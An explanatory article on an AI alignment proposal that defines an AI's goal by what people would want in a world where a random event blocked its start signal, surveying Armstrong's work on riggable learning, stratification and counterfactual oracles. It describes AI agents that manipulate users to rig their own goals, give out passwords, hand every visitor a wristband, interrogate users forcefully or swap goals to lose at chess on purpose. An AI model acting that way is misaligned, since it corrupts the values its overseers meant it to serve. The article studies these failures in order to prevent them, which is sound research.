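# Defining human values by worlds where a chance event prevented the AI's influence

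## Why refer an AI's goal to people it never influenced

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. One proposal defines a powerful AI's goal by what people would have wanted in a counterfactual world where a chance event, such as random noise blocking its start signal, kept the AI from ever running. The people in that world carry on without the AI and decide what its goal should be. The actual AI must work out what they would have decided and pursue that. This is meant to let the AI predict these people without being able to persuade, deceive or alter them.

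For any AI that learns its goal from people, changing what they want may be easier than giving them what they want. The proposal responds to this problem.

### Pointing to a goal instead of writing it down

The direct way to give an AI a goal is to write one. Short goals go wrong when the system pursuing them is powerful enough. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of a system trained to make humans smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam. Designers can add exceptions, but the list has to grow with the AI's power, and nobody knows how to finish it.

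In indirect specification, the designers describe a procedure for finding out what is valuable, such as asking what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing values themselves. The AI's goal is whatever that procedure yields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *indirect normativity*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond, and he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humankind and to everything people might come to know or become. The AI should act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", where those extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement is a matter of degree, and a minority's strong, settled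 wish can outweigh a majority's weak, confused one. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to stop or call a programmer where the extrapolation became too unpredictable or self-contradictory, and to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

Coherent extrapolated volition is a description in prose, and its author called part of it poetry. Eight years later, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to specify a goal of this kind exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). His construction places an emulation of a human being, a faithful computer model of that person's mind, in a hypothetical environment with enormous resources. The emulated person can think for as long as necessary, and the AI's utility is whatever that person finally settles on. Nobody has to run this process, because the AI only has to reason about how it would come out. Christiano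 presented this as the first precisely specified goal, to his knowledge, that does not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. The precision was useful in itself because critics could now say which step fails.

### The incentive to change the answer

A more practical approach is to let the AI learn its goal from actual people while it works, but the AI already has some goal, or some guess at one, while it is learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives such an agent a motive to manipulate the process that selects its values. Making the AI uncertain about its values only partly helps. According to Armstrong's post *Learning values versus indifference*, an AI with ordinary uncertainty of this kind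 has a reason to learn more about its values and protect the learning process, but also a reason to manipulate the values.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the motive with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". A child who wants the highest score under whatever goal the answer sets will ask the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, because choosing which parent to ask already determined the goal.

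The problem gets worse if asking the mother loses the child a point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 minus 1 is 9 and asking the father leads to only 1. The child accepts this loss, which counts against it by both the banker's and the doctor's standards, so that the easier standard applies. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable when the learner's choices can push it towards one goal or another.

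An AI can have the same reason to manipulate its users as in the case of the parents. People have biases that an AI could exploit, even by accident. The manipulation can also be mundane. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that is meant to ask a user for a secret password but gives the password away, because it is rewarded when the user types the right one.

Extrapolation does not by itself remove the AI's motive to alter people. If an AI extrapolates Fred's wishes from the state of his brain, and can alter Fred before reading that state, then it can choose the starting point. The result would be what a better-informed version of the altered Fred wants. A definition based on what people would want therefore still has to specify which people, and they must be people the AI has not influenced.

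### A note on a sheet of paper

Armstrong's usual illustration is a written note. If a new AI is told to pursue the goal that someone wrote on a sheet of paper an hour ago, it may have to search for the note or infer its contents, but it can't change what that person wrote then. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that will be on the paper in an hour, it can write down an easy goal itself or persuade the writer to choose one. Persuasion would be harder for anyone to notice.

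The note from an hour ago is not good enough for many purposes, because the people who wrote it had no time to think or had not yet understood the question. Designers would like to use the later, more considered note without giving the AI a chance to forge it. They can do this with a third instruction, which tells the AI to pursue the goal that people *would* have written on the paper in an hour's time if the AI had never been on. Armstrong and colleagues observe that the AI can still write its own message on the paper, but that this message carries no information about what people would have written without the AI.

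Armstrong's *Simplified explanation of stratification* explains why the AI gains nothing under this rule by forging the note that states its goal. The AI scores each option by the goal people would have written without its influence, and that goal is the same whichever option it chooses. Forgery can even count as a loss, because a later version of the AI might obey the forged note and pursue the wrong goal. A note that people wrote undisturbed is still useful as evidence, since it may resemble the one they would have written without the AI. An AI that could work out the counterfactual note in advance would not need this evidence.

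Armstrong calls a way of learning with this property *uninfluenceable*. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (2017), he describes it as one whose outcome depends only on some outside fact that the agent has no control over. The AI's actions can reveal its goal but cannot change it. However, what people would have written is a claim about a world that does not exist, so nobody could look it up, and somebody has to specify which world that is.

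### Why the AI's absence should be an accident

"If the AI had never been on" is vague because the AI could have stayed off for many reasons. The laboratory might have gone bankrupt, or its staff might have discovered something frightening in the code. People would write different notes in each case. Three ideas from probability and decision theory explain how a chance event helps, and the later arguments about the proposal also depend on them.

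A utility function assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome if the agent takes that action. An action with a 30 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 70 percent chance of an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 3.

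*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing among only those cases where another thing holds. Write X for the event that the AI comes on and ¬X ("not X") for the chance event that prevents it. The probability that people write a particular goal, given ¬X, is then

P(goal | ¬X) = P(goal and ¬X) / P(¬X).

If noise blocks the AI in one case out of a million, and people write that goal in 70 percent of the blocked cases, the probability that they write it given ¬X is 0.7, however rare ¬X is. Armstrong and Levinstein use this so that the designers almost certainly get their AI, while the world without it stays well defined.

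The last idea is the difference between observing an event and intervening to cause it. A falling barometer needle is a reason to expect a storm because a drop in air pressure normally moves it, but it is no such reason if someone pushed the needle down by hand. Similarly, learning that a laboratory left its AI off would be evidence about the laboratory, perhaps that its staff had become afraid to run it, whereas forcing the AI to stay off would leave the staff as they were.

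A good chance event makes this difference almost disappear. If random noise decides whether the AI comes on, and nothing earlier in history affects the noise, then finding the AI off gives us no information about the people who built it. We should therefore expect the same things of them whether we observe ¬X or cause it. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, and note that a causal or counterfactual supposition might be preferable for someone interested only in what the AI brings about. How closely the two approaches agree matters a good deal for the proposal, and is less settled than the case of ideal noise suggests.

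### From reduced impact to learned values

Armstrong first developed this device for purposes other than defining an AI's goals. A related idea appears in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which adjusts an AI's utility function so that the AI has no stake in how one random event turns out, such as a quantum measurement wired to explosives that would destroy it. Two years later, in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he wanted to make an AI leave the world mostly alone, which requires comparing the world to one without the AI. To get such a world, he sent the AI's source code down a wire where a random event had a small chance of erasing it.

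In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (February 2013), Armstrong thought it was risky to have a working AI imagine a universe in which nobody had turned it on, so he preferred that the real and imagined worlds diverge at a random process that had yet to happen. In *Reduced impact AI*, published that November, he moved the point of divergence to the AI's own start signal and called this his favorite method for defining the AI's absence. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) then generalized the method. The designer takes a random event the AI cannot manipulate, makes whatever matters depend on it, and defines the counterfactual by the outcome that did not occur.

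In all of this work on impact, the world without the AI was a baseline that the AI was supposed to keep the actual world close to. Armstrong took the step to the present proposal in 2016, when he began to treat such a world as the source of an AI's values. In *Stratified learning and action*, the AI maximizes human values as it would have estimated them if it had only estimated values and done nothing else. The post on stratification connects this to the older device, since the event that defines the counterfactual can be some other process that would have stopped the AI from being turned on. The 2017 posts and the 2020 paper with Leike and colleagues supplied the general theory.

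The proposal examined here is partly a reconstruction, because nobody has assembled its parts into one finished design. The start signal comes from the work on reduced impact and the learning rule from the work on values. Several of the most serious difficulties appear only in short posts or in readers' replies. The 2020 paper comes closest to a full statement, but its formal construction relies on what would have happened if the AI had followed some fixed course of behavior, not on a chance event. The proposal's central idea is still in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking an AI for predictions on the assumption that its output has no influence on the world, for instance because someone deletes it immediately.

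In *Counterfactual do-what-I-mean* (2016), Armstrong suggested that an AI given an instruction such as "increase human happiness" should follow the meaning that a pure learning algorithm would have arrived at. An early reader asked what this added to Christiano's proposal. Armstrong replied that the ideas were very similar, but that his did not need such an ideal setup. The reader still did not see why it should be easier to infer what an algorithm would learn in a situation that never happens than to infer what people would conclude after very long thought.

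If a chance event makes the AI's start signal fail, the people who wake up to that failure are, at first, exactly the people we know. An AI could predict them from ordinary evidence, and we would have some reason to accept their judgment as our own. A person thinking for ages inside a hypothetical computer, by contrast, is unlike anybody who has ever lived.

How much this answer is worth depends on whether the counterfactual world stays like ours. Its people have just watched something very improbable happen, and Armstrong worried in *Humans get different counterfactuals* (2015) that they might stop trusting all their models of the world, or dismiss the event and turn the AI on anyway. The longer they deliberate, the further their world can drift from the actual one. They may also build another AI, and a statement of their values written under its influence would be hardly better than one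 forged by the first. The original AI may still have some influence through the history the two worlds share before the chance event, which includes its design and whatever its makers had already worked out about how it would behave.

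## How a chance event defines the counterfactual world

To make the AI's absence an accident, designers have to build something that can fail at random. Armstrong and Levinstein propose turning the AI on with a signal sent along a wire. The wire runs through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that the gas interrupts it. The designers choose the probability of ¬X, written ε (epsilon), when they build the device.

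¬X is consistent with many possible worlds. After the signal fails, the staff might repair the wire or go home, and the weather might improve or worsen. The "counterfactual world" is therefore shorthand for a probability distribution, P(world | ¬X), over all the ways things could go.

### Why ε can be small but not zero

Let h stand for a possible history of the world up to the moment of the signal. If the noise in the gas is independent of that history, then

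P(world and ¬X) = Σ P(h) × ε × P(world | h, ¬X),

where the sum runs over all possible histories. Dividing by P(¬X), which is ε, gives

P(world | ¬X) = Σ P(h) × P(world | h, ¬X).

The probability ε that the signal is blocked cancels out of the distribution. The distribution combines the ways events would continue from each history with the signal blocked, weighted by the probability of that history. If the designers cut ε from one in a thousand to one in a million, every continuation with the signal blocked becomes a thousand times less likely, so their proportions stay the same.

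The cancellation assumes that nothing else changes along with ε. But the staff are part of the history, and if they know the odds, a one-in-a-billion failure will puzzle them more than a one-in-a-hundred failure. Changing ε would then change P(world | h, ¬X) through their beliefs.

If ε is exactly zero, the definition becomes zero divided by zero. In his 2010 work on utility indifference, Armstrong noted that the AI's calculation breaks down if it learns beforehand that the rare outcome cannot happen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a similar failure for scenarios that contradict an AI's training data, where any assignment of probabilities could appear valid. An AI that took its goal from such a scenario would have no definite goal.

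The running AI knows that the signal got through, so by its current knowledge ¬X has a probability of about zero. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use a *prior* distribution, the probabilities from before the event. The AI can still use what it learns later about the shared history. For example, an old diary that shows what the staff cared about before the launch makes some histories more probable and others less, and the AI can apply that update to the world where the signal was blocked. It has to leave out anything it knows only because the signal arrived.

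### What the event has to be like

The AI must not be able to change the probability of the event. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event *unriggable* if, from any point in history onward, its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Their example is a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot earns reward for both jobs, its best policy is to give everybody a wristband, because that creates more customers. The event "this visitor has a wristband" is riggable because the robot controls who gets one.

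A human also checks the ID of one visitor in a hundred, chosen at random, and the robot has no control over that choice. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if the robot's rewards count only for the visitors the human checks, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The robot doesn't know who will be checked, so the rare checks affect how it treats every visitor. The blocked signal has a similar role, and the AI must have no control over whether the signal is blocked. An AI that is off cannot tamper with the gas, so the start signal easily meets this requirement unless the AI was already active in some form, for example during training.

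Nobody should be able to predict the event either. If the laboratory's staff could predict the failure, they would behave differently in the hours before it, and the noise would no longer be independent of history. Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to an ordinary coin toss because the probability of a quantum outcome stays constant, whereas anyone who measures a coin's speed and spin can revise the odds. His second choice was a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

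In his 2015 post on counterfactuals, Armstrong listed other possible sources of randomness, including a well-defined chaotic process and the result of a past process, recorded but not yet revealed. He also allowed for something in the AI's own decisions, provided that the AI cannot access the information.

The moment when the two worlds diverge depends on the source of the chance event. With a quantum measurement, they diverge when the measurement happens. With a recorded result, they diverge when the random process took place, perhaps weeks before anyone reads the record, so nothing in between may depend on the result. With a chaotic gas that obeys deterministic laws, the same arrangement of molecules would always lead to the same outcome, so a world where the gas blocks the signal must already have differed slightly from ours beforehand. The two worlds' earlier histories are therefore only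 approximately the same, though the difference is far too small to affect what anybody in the laboratory thought or did.

The event should also change as little as possible apart from keeping the AI off. A citywide power cut would stop the AI, but the people who were supposed to write down its goal would be dealing with an emergency. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest putting the AI in a sealed box, mainly to keep people from seeing whether it is active rather than to confine it. A box could also help here, because if the staff have agreed to write their note an hour after sending the signal and can't tell whether the signal arrived, they can follow the same routine in both worlds.

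Finally, the event has to cover copies of the AI and its successors. If a backup starts from a second wire, blocking the first wire leaves a world with the AI in it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, discuss this problem for Oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. They want an Oracle to predict some quantity F as it would turn out if a random event E₁ erased the Oracle's answer before anyone read it. If people would put the same question to a second Oracle after an erasure, the first Oracle will predict a world in which they read the second Oracle's answer. The users wanted the expected value of F given both E₁ and E₂, the event that erases the second Oracle's answer, but the first Oracle predicts the expected value given only E₁. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second Oracle the same question after an erasure. *Conditioning Predictive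 Models* (2023) gives a broader requirement, that the counterfactual world should contain no AI predictors or that people there should ignore them.

Designers could instead define the counterfactual by the failure of every wire at once. If two independent wires each fail one time in a million, both fail together one time in a trillion, so ε shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. A single random draw that controlled every copy would keep ε from shrinking this way.

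If people try again to turn on the AI, and each attempt meets fresh noise in the gas, the second attempt will almost certainly succeed, and the world without the AI will last only a few minutes. A stored random draw that blocks every later attempt would keep the AI off for longer, though the staff might eventually find the stored value and bypass it.

### Before the start, after a run, or between answer and reader

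When the random event acts on the start signal, the counterfactual world still has the project's staff and everything they had produced up to then, including the code and hardware, and lacks only the running AI. The staff know that they built a powerful system and that it failed to start, and they may know a good deal about how it works. They are therefore well informed about the AI whose goal they are setting, and they also have it ready to switch on.

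A random shutdown some time after the start would give people experience of the AI before they had to judge what it should do, and would spare them a puzzling failure on launch day. Armstrong's 2010 scenario with the explosives has this form. But if the shutdown comes after a month, the actual and counterfactual worlds share that month. Whatever the AI tells people during it will shape the goal they write afterwards, so an AI that takes its goal from them has a month to persuade them. This timing is safe only if the AI could not influence anyone before the shutdown, and then people would learn little from the month.

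Erasing the output removes less, because the AI runs in both worlds and in the counterfactual one its answer is deleted before anyone reads it. Armstrong suggested this early on, in the discussion under his post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, by passing an Oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them. A reader had proposed the simpler trick of giving the AI a prior probability of zero for the outcome it should disregard. Armstrong replied that this would make the AI believe impossible things. If the process did delete an answer, the AI would know that an event it had considered impossible had happened.

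Armstrong and O'Rourke later built the counterfactual Oracle on this idea. In the world where the erasure happens, the AI still works, an automatic system has recorded its hidden answer, and the staff know that it produced one. Only the content of the answer is missing. This is enough to prevent the AI's influence if the answer is its only way of affecting anything, as Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

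A blocked start and an erased answer are nearly equivalent if people only have to write a note within the hour, as long as the AI's box does not leak. The difference grows if they are supposed to deliberate for years. After an erasure, they could consult the working AI again at any time, while after a blocked start they would at least have to start one first. The blocked start is therefore better for defining a goal, and the erased answer is suited to short predictions.

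### The trouble with imagining a different output

The wire is needed because a program with fixed code and fixed input has only one output when the machine works properly. If the AI instead asked what people would have written had its program worked properly but produced a different output, such as a blank page, it would be asking about a contradictory world. Similarly, if a program adds 2 and 2 and prints 4, a world where the same program works properly and prints 5 is a world where 2 plus 2 equals 5. In the standard account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a statement and its negation are never both true in a possible world. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including every possible answer to the question of what people would have written.

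An AI that has not yet worked out its own output can suppose either answer without noticing the contradiction. The contradiction becomes apparent when something else depends on the same computation. In a comment on Armstrong's 2015 post, the AI researcher Nate Soares considered an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. When the agent supposes that it defects, should it suppose that the copy defects too, or hold the copy's choice fixed? Armstrong answered that he meant his device for events that could have turned out some other way, not for questions about the agent's own decision.

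A blocked signal avoids this puzzle because the program is the same in both worlds and would give the same output if anyone ran it. In the counterfactual world, nobody succeeds in running it, which is an ordinary physical situation.

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to imagine a different program in the AI's place, one that follows a default policy such as doing nothing, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do in their paper on indifference methods. The substitution is harmless in their mathematical model because nothing else in the model depends on which program the agent runs. But a real laboratory has chosen its program after studying and testing it. If the AI did nothing from the moment it was turned on, the earlier test results would no longer make sense, and the staff would start looking for the reason.

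Designers could also change the AI's model of the world instead of the world itself. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) has the AI construct a world model that deliberately differs from reality. The AI works out which action would be best in that model and then performs it in the real world. This needs no rare event, so ε no longer matters. But the designers must be able to specify which part of the model to change. That is harder than identifying a physical wire, because a model that the AI has learned may have no distinct part that represents "this AI".

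### Conditioning, intervening and the nearest world

Even with a physical event, there is more than one way to suppose that it happened. Imagine that there is a 10 percent chance before the launch that the laboratory is badly run. The gas is less stable in a badly run laboratory and blocks the signal 9 times in 1,000, compared with once in 1,000 in a well-run one. The staff of a badly run laboratory would write a hasty goal, and the staff of a well-run one would write a careful goal.

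Conditioning on ¬X treats the failure as evidence about the laboratory. The probability that the laboratory is badly run and the signal is blocked is 0.1 × 0.009 = 0.0009, and the probability that it is well run and the signal is blocked is 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. The hasty goal therefore has a probability of 50 percent given ¬X. Intervening to block the signal provides no evidence about the laboratory, so the probability of the hasty goal stays at 10 percent.

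Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, gives a formula that shows where the two part ways. He writes do(¬X) for an intervention that brings ¬X about, and the two calculations are then

P(world | ¬X) = P(world and ¬X) / P(¬X)

P(world | do(¬X)) = P(world and ¬X) / P(¬X | past).

Here "past" means everything in that world before the event. For the badly run laboratory, the second formula gives 0.0009 / 0.009, which is the correct 10 percent. The formulas agree whenever P(¬X | past) equals P(¬X), that is, when the noise has the same chance of blocking the signal whatever came before. A good chance event has this property. The event in the leaky laboratory does not, so conditioning gives the hasty goal five times the weight it should have.

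The philosopher David Lewis analyzed counterfactuals in terms of nearest possible worlds. On his analysis, what would have happened if the gas had blocked the signal is what happens in the worlds most similar to the actual one where it did. If the actual laboratory is well run, it is also well run in those worlds, and the goal is certainly the careful one. If the actual laboratory is badly run, the goal is certainly the hasty one. Someone who doesn't know whether the laboratory is well run should average the two cases, which gives the hasty goal 10 percent again. Lewis's general method, called *imaging*, moves the probability of each excluded world to the remaining worlds nearest to it.

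Pearl shows that imaging matches intervention if worlds with the same history count as equally near, and equally near worlds receive probability in proportion to their prior probabilities. The first condition matters for the proposal because if nearness meant overall resemblance, including later events, the nearest blocked world might be one where an engineer fixes the wire within a minute and the AI runs after all. Lewis's ranking of similarities avoids favoring that world. It puts most weight on avoiding large violations of natural law and on matching the actual facts exactly over as wide a region as possible, and gives approximate resemblance little or no weight. Under deterministic laws, his method usually needs a "miracle", a small violation of those laws, to make the event happen without changing the past. A truly random event doesn't need one, because the laws permit either outcome.

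Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* proves that in acyclic causal models, where no chain of causes loops back on itself, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities and both are conditional probabilities. Conditioning on ¬X alone can still give the wrong answer, as it does in the leaky laboratory, so the designers have to choose carefully what to condition on.

The choice between a causal and an evidential counterfactual also affects whether an AI can manipulate its goal. In the comments under *The best value indifference method so far*, a reader questioned the author about a setup with a quantum event and a button. The author conceded that an AI could influence the evidential version of the counterfactual but not the causal one, and promised to correct the post.

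Defining the goal by intervention thus looks safer, but it requires the AI to have a correct account of what influences the gas. Without one, the AI cannot work out P(¬X | past). Conditioning needs no such account, but it depends on the designers having found noise that is independent of everything before it. Conditioning is therefore reasonable when the chance event is a quantum measurement, while intervention is the better choice when the event involves a gas canister that somebody has to maintain.

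### From a baseline to a source of values

In the work on reduced impact, the blocked world served only as a baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein give an AI with an ordinary task, such as filtering spam, the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. R measures how far the world given X departs from the world given ¬X.

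Two complete worlds can never match exactly, because one contains a running AI and the other does not. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore compare them on perhaps billions of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of R is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these values. They compare probabilities because small causes can have large, unforeseeable effects, which they do not want to count as high impact. For example, an AI might decide a close election by making breakfast for a fickle voter who picks a different candidate after eating apricots instead of biscuits.

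Suppose an AI is penalized for making the world differ from a baseline, the world without the AI. Once it has done something with a large effect, the penalty pushes it to undo as much of that effect as it can, whatever harm the reversal causes. Naiff and Goel (2023) call this the offsetting problem in *Low-impact agency*. For example, if the AI has built a dam and people have settled downstream, it has a reason to remove the dam. Naiff and Goel argue that using the world's state when the AI was first turned on as the baseline is worse, because the AI would then try to stop changes that other people make.

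An AI that takes its goal from the blocked world has no such reason to undo what it has done, because it must carry out what the counterfactual humans decided, even if that changes the actual world enormously. It can also ignore the air pressure in Dhaka, unless that affects the decision.

In exchange, the proposal depends far more than a measure of impact does on the state of mind of a few people. A failed signal would confuse a handful of engineers, but this would hardly affect a measure of impact that covers billions of features. In this proposal, the same engineers decide what a powerful AI should do, so their confusion can change the AI's goal.

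## Computing a goal from the world without the AI

In the actual world the start signal gets through, so the people involved never write the note they would have written after a failed launch. The AI has to infer what the note would have said. It will usually be unsure, so it needs a rule for acting on a goal it has only partly worked out.

Suppose the answer can only be one of two utility functions, u or v. The AI considers each policy π, a complete plan for what to do in any situation it might meet, and gives it the score

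S(π) = P(answer is u | ¬X) · E(u | π) + P(answer is v | ¬X) · E(v | π).

The AI then follows the policy with the highest score. The probabilities are for the world where noise blocked the signal, while the expectations are for the actual world, where the AI is running. E(u | π) is the amount of u the AI expects to bring about in the actual world by following π.

The policy π does not appear in the probabilities because the counterfactual humans are assumed to give the same answer with the same probability whatever the AI decides to do. The whole construction depends on this assumption, which can fail because of the history that the two worlds share.

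Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for u and 0.3 for v. Plan A would produce 10 units of u and no v, and plan B would produce 12 units of v and no u. An AI that takes its goal from the actual paper and can rewrite it will write "v", carry out plan B and score 12. Under the rule, plan A scores 0.7 × 10 = 7 and plan B scores 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, so the AI carries out plan A. Writing "v" on the actual paper first would gain it nothing, because 0.7 and 0.3 are not the probabilities of what that paper says. A compromise plan that produced 8 units of each would score 8, so the AI would prefer it to both.

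### Finding out before acting

The AI can do better than plan A if it first works out the answer, perhaps by reading old diaries or talking to the staff. It would then carry out plan A if the answer is u and plan B if the answer is v, for an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6.

The formula gives this figure only if E(u | π) means the amount of u to expect *in the cases where the answer is u*. An AI that investigates first will carry out plan A in exactly those cases. If it averaged over all cases instead, it would expect 7 units of u and 3.6 of v from investigating, and would score the investigation at 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 5.98. That is less than plan A scores on its own, so the AI would never bother to find out what people wanted. The full rule is therefore

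S(π) = P(answer is u | ¬X) · E(u | π, answer is u) + P(answer is v | ¬X) · E(v | π, answer is v).

For a plan that ignores the answer, like A or B alone, both versions usually give the same number.

Even imperfect evidence is useful. A diary that points to the right answer four times in five would raise the score from 7 to 8.48. The AI therefore still has a motive to learn about the goal, though it no longer has one to change it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) warn that an agent of this kind might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about their preferences. The AI is deterred from such methods only to the extent that u and v penalize them, which depends on whether the people who wrote u and v would have thought to object.

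### Stratification

Armstrong's first version of the rule used a default action in place of a chance event. Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, writes ∅ for the default and scores an action a by

Eₛ(a) = P(people choose u | ∅) · E∅,u(u | a) + P(people choose v | ∅) · E∅,v(v | a).

To work out the first half, the AI supposes that it takes the default action and that people choose u. From this it infers the background facts that its action cannot affect, such as people's characters and what they have already written. It then holds those facts fixed, replaces the default with a, and calculates how much u would result. The second half works the same way for v. Armstrong puts all the randomness into the background facts, so that they and the AI's action determine everything that follows. The possible worlds fall into layers, or strata, according to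 the goal people would have chosen under the default, and the AI judges each layer by that goal.

An example with a lottery ticket shows why the layers are useful. Suppose people are equally likely to choose u or v, and the AI will later work for whichever one they actually choose. The AI holds a ticket with a one in ten chance of winning. Without the prize money, u will stay at 0 and v at 0.5. With the money, the AI can raise the chosen goal to 1. If the AI doesn't influence the choice, the expected value of u is 0.1 when people choose u, and the expected value of v is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 when they choose v. The average is 0.325.

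The AI could instead make sure that people choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. One older remedy for manipulation adjusts the AI's reward as though the probability of u had stayed at one half. Under this adjustment, the strategy has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. People now choose u only when the ticket wins, so u reaches 1 whenever they choose it, and the adjustment treats the one in ten chance of winning as an even chance. Armstrong calls this kind of failure an infinite improbability drive.

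Stratification gives the trick a score of 0.3. In the layer where people would have chosen u, the ticket still wins one time in ten, so the expected value of u is 0.1. In the layer where they would have chosen v, a winning ticket makes them choose u and the AI spends the money on the wrong goal, so v stays at 0.5 whether or not the ticket wins. The average of 0.1 and 0.5 is 0.3, which is worse than leaving people alone.

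Armstrong compares this with an action that raises u to 1 and leaves v at 0.5, while some unrelated process cuts the chance that people choose u to one in ten. As in the lottery trick, an observer would see people choose u one time in ten, with u at 1 when they do and v at 0.5 when they don't. Yet this action scores 0.75, which is the right score because u is 1 even in the worlds where people choose v.

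Armstrong meant stratification to make the AI indifferent to people's choice of goal, but *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference* describes a case where an earlier version did not. Two random events are linked so that whichever goal people choose scores 0 and the other scores 1. The AI cannot affect the choice, but it can reverse the link, and under stratification it does. Armstrong found this odd for a theory of indifference but sensible, since it amounts to waiting until the choice is clear and then pursuing the chosen goal. This is the right behavior for an AI that is supposed to serve a goal it cannot alter.

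### Choosing the default

The AI never has to carry out the default policy, so the default can be something that nobody would want it to do. *Simplified explanation of stratification* gives the example of a default of taking people apart to see what they prefer. If the preferences found that way would clearly include not being taken apart, the AI leaves people intact and tries to deduce what it would have found. A bad default can still distort the goal, because the goal is computed from people as they would have been under that default. If the default were to flatter everybody, for example, the AI would get the goals of people who had been flattered. Everitt and colleagues therefore call for a default designed to have as little influence as possible on the goal.

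By supposing the default, the AI can also work out which facts would have determined the answer, so the designers don't have to list them. The note already on the paper determines what will be written there in an hour if the AI does nothing, but if the AI acts, the later note may depend on a person's change of mind or on the AI's own handwriting.

Armstrong's usual defaults, doing nothing or only learning about human values, both require the AI to imagine its own program behaving differently. He noted that using a separate cause that keeps the AI off avoids this. Replacing ∅ with ¬X in the stratified formula gives the rule at the start of this section.

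### Why an unbiased learner can still pick its own goal

Armstrong later replaced stratification with a more general method, *counterfactual reward learning*, which Armstrong and colleagues formalized in 2020. In their model, an *environment* is a full account of how the world would respond to anything the AI might do, and the AI doesn't know which environment it is in. A *learning process* takes a complete history of actions and observations and assigns a probability to each candidate goal. Weighting the goals by these probabilities gives an average goal.

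The process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the AI's choice of policy doesn't affect the average goal it should expect to end up with. Otherwise it is riggable, or "biased" in some of Armstrong's earlier writing. A stricter condition, *uninfluenceable*, requires that the environment alone determine the probability of each goal.

The example of the child who asks a parent about careers shows the difference. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the family, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is instead equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the chances are even whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career isn't settled until the child chooses whom to ask, which makes the process influenceable.

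An unbiased AI can still choose its goal at random. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can wait for a human to name one of two goals, each equally likely, or toss a coin and adopt the result. If the learning process accepts the coin toss, the average goal is an equal mix of the two whether the agent waits or tosses, so the process is unriggable. The agent may well prefer the coin because it can then start work at once, even though the toss teaches it nothing about what the human wanted.

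Choosing the AI's goal by a coin toss can also let the AI reverse that goal. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a toss, and is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it will want its own side to lose. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so this process is also unriggable. The agent makes the swap because deliberately losing at chess is much easier than winning.

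Counterfactual reward learning repairs any of these processes in the same way. For each environment μ, the AI works out what it would have learned by following a default policy π₀:

P(goal | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(goal | h),

where the sum runs over all complete histories h. It then averages over environments, according to how probable each one is given everything it has actually seen:

P(goal | evidence) = Σ P(goal | μ) · P(μ | evidence).

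The AI's real actions affect only its evidence about μ. If the default policy is to wait for the human, a coin toss no longer counts as learning. If the default policy in the chess game is to leave the goals alone, the agent's goal after the swap is for its own side to win. If a blocked signal replaces the default policy, the same calculation gives the probabilities P(answer is u | ¬X) and P(answer is v | ¬X), improved by whatever the AI has since learned about the people and their past.

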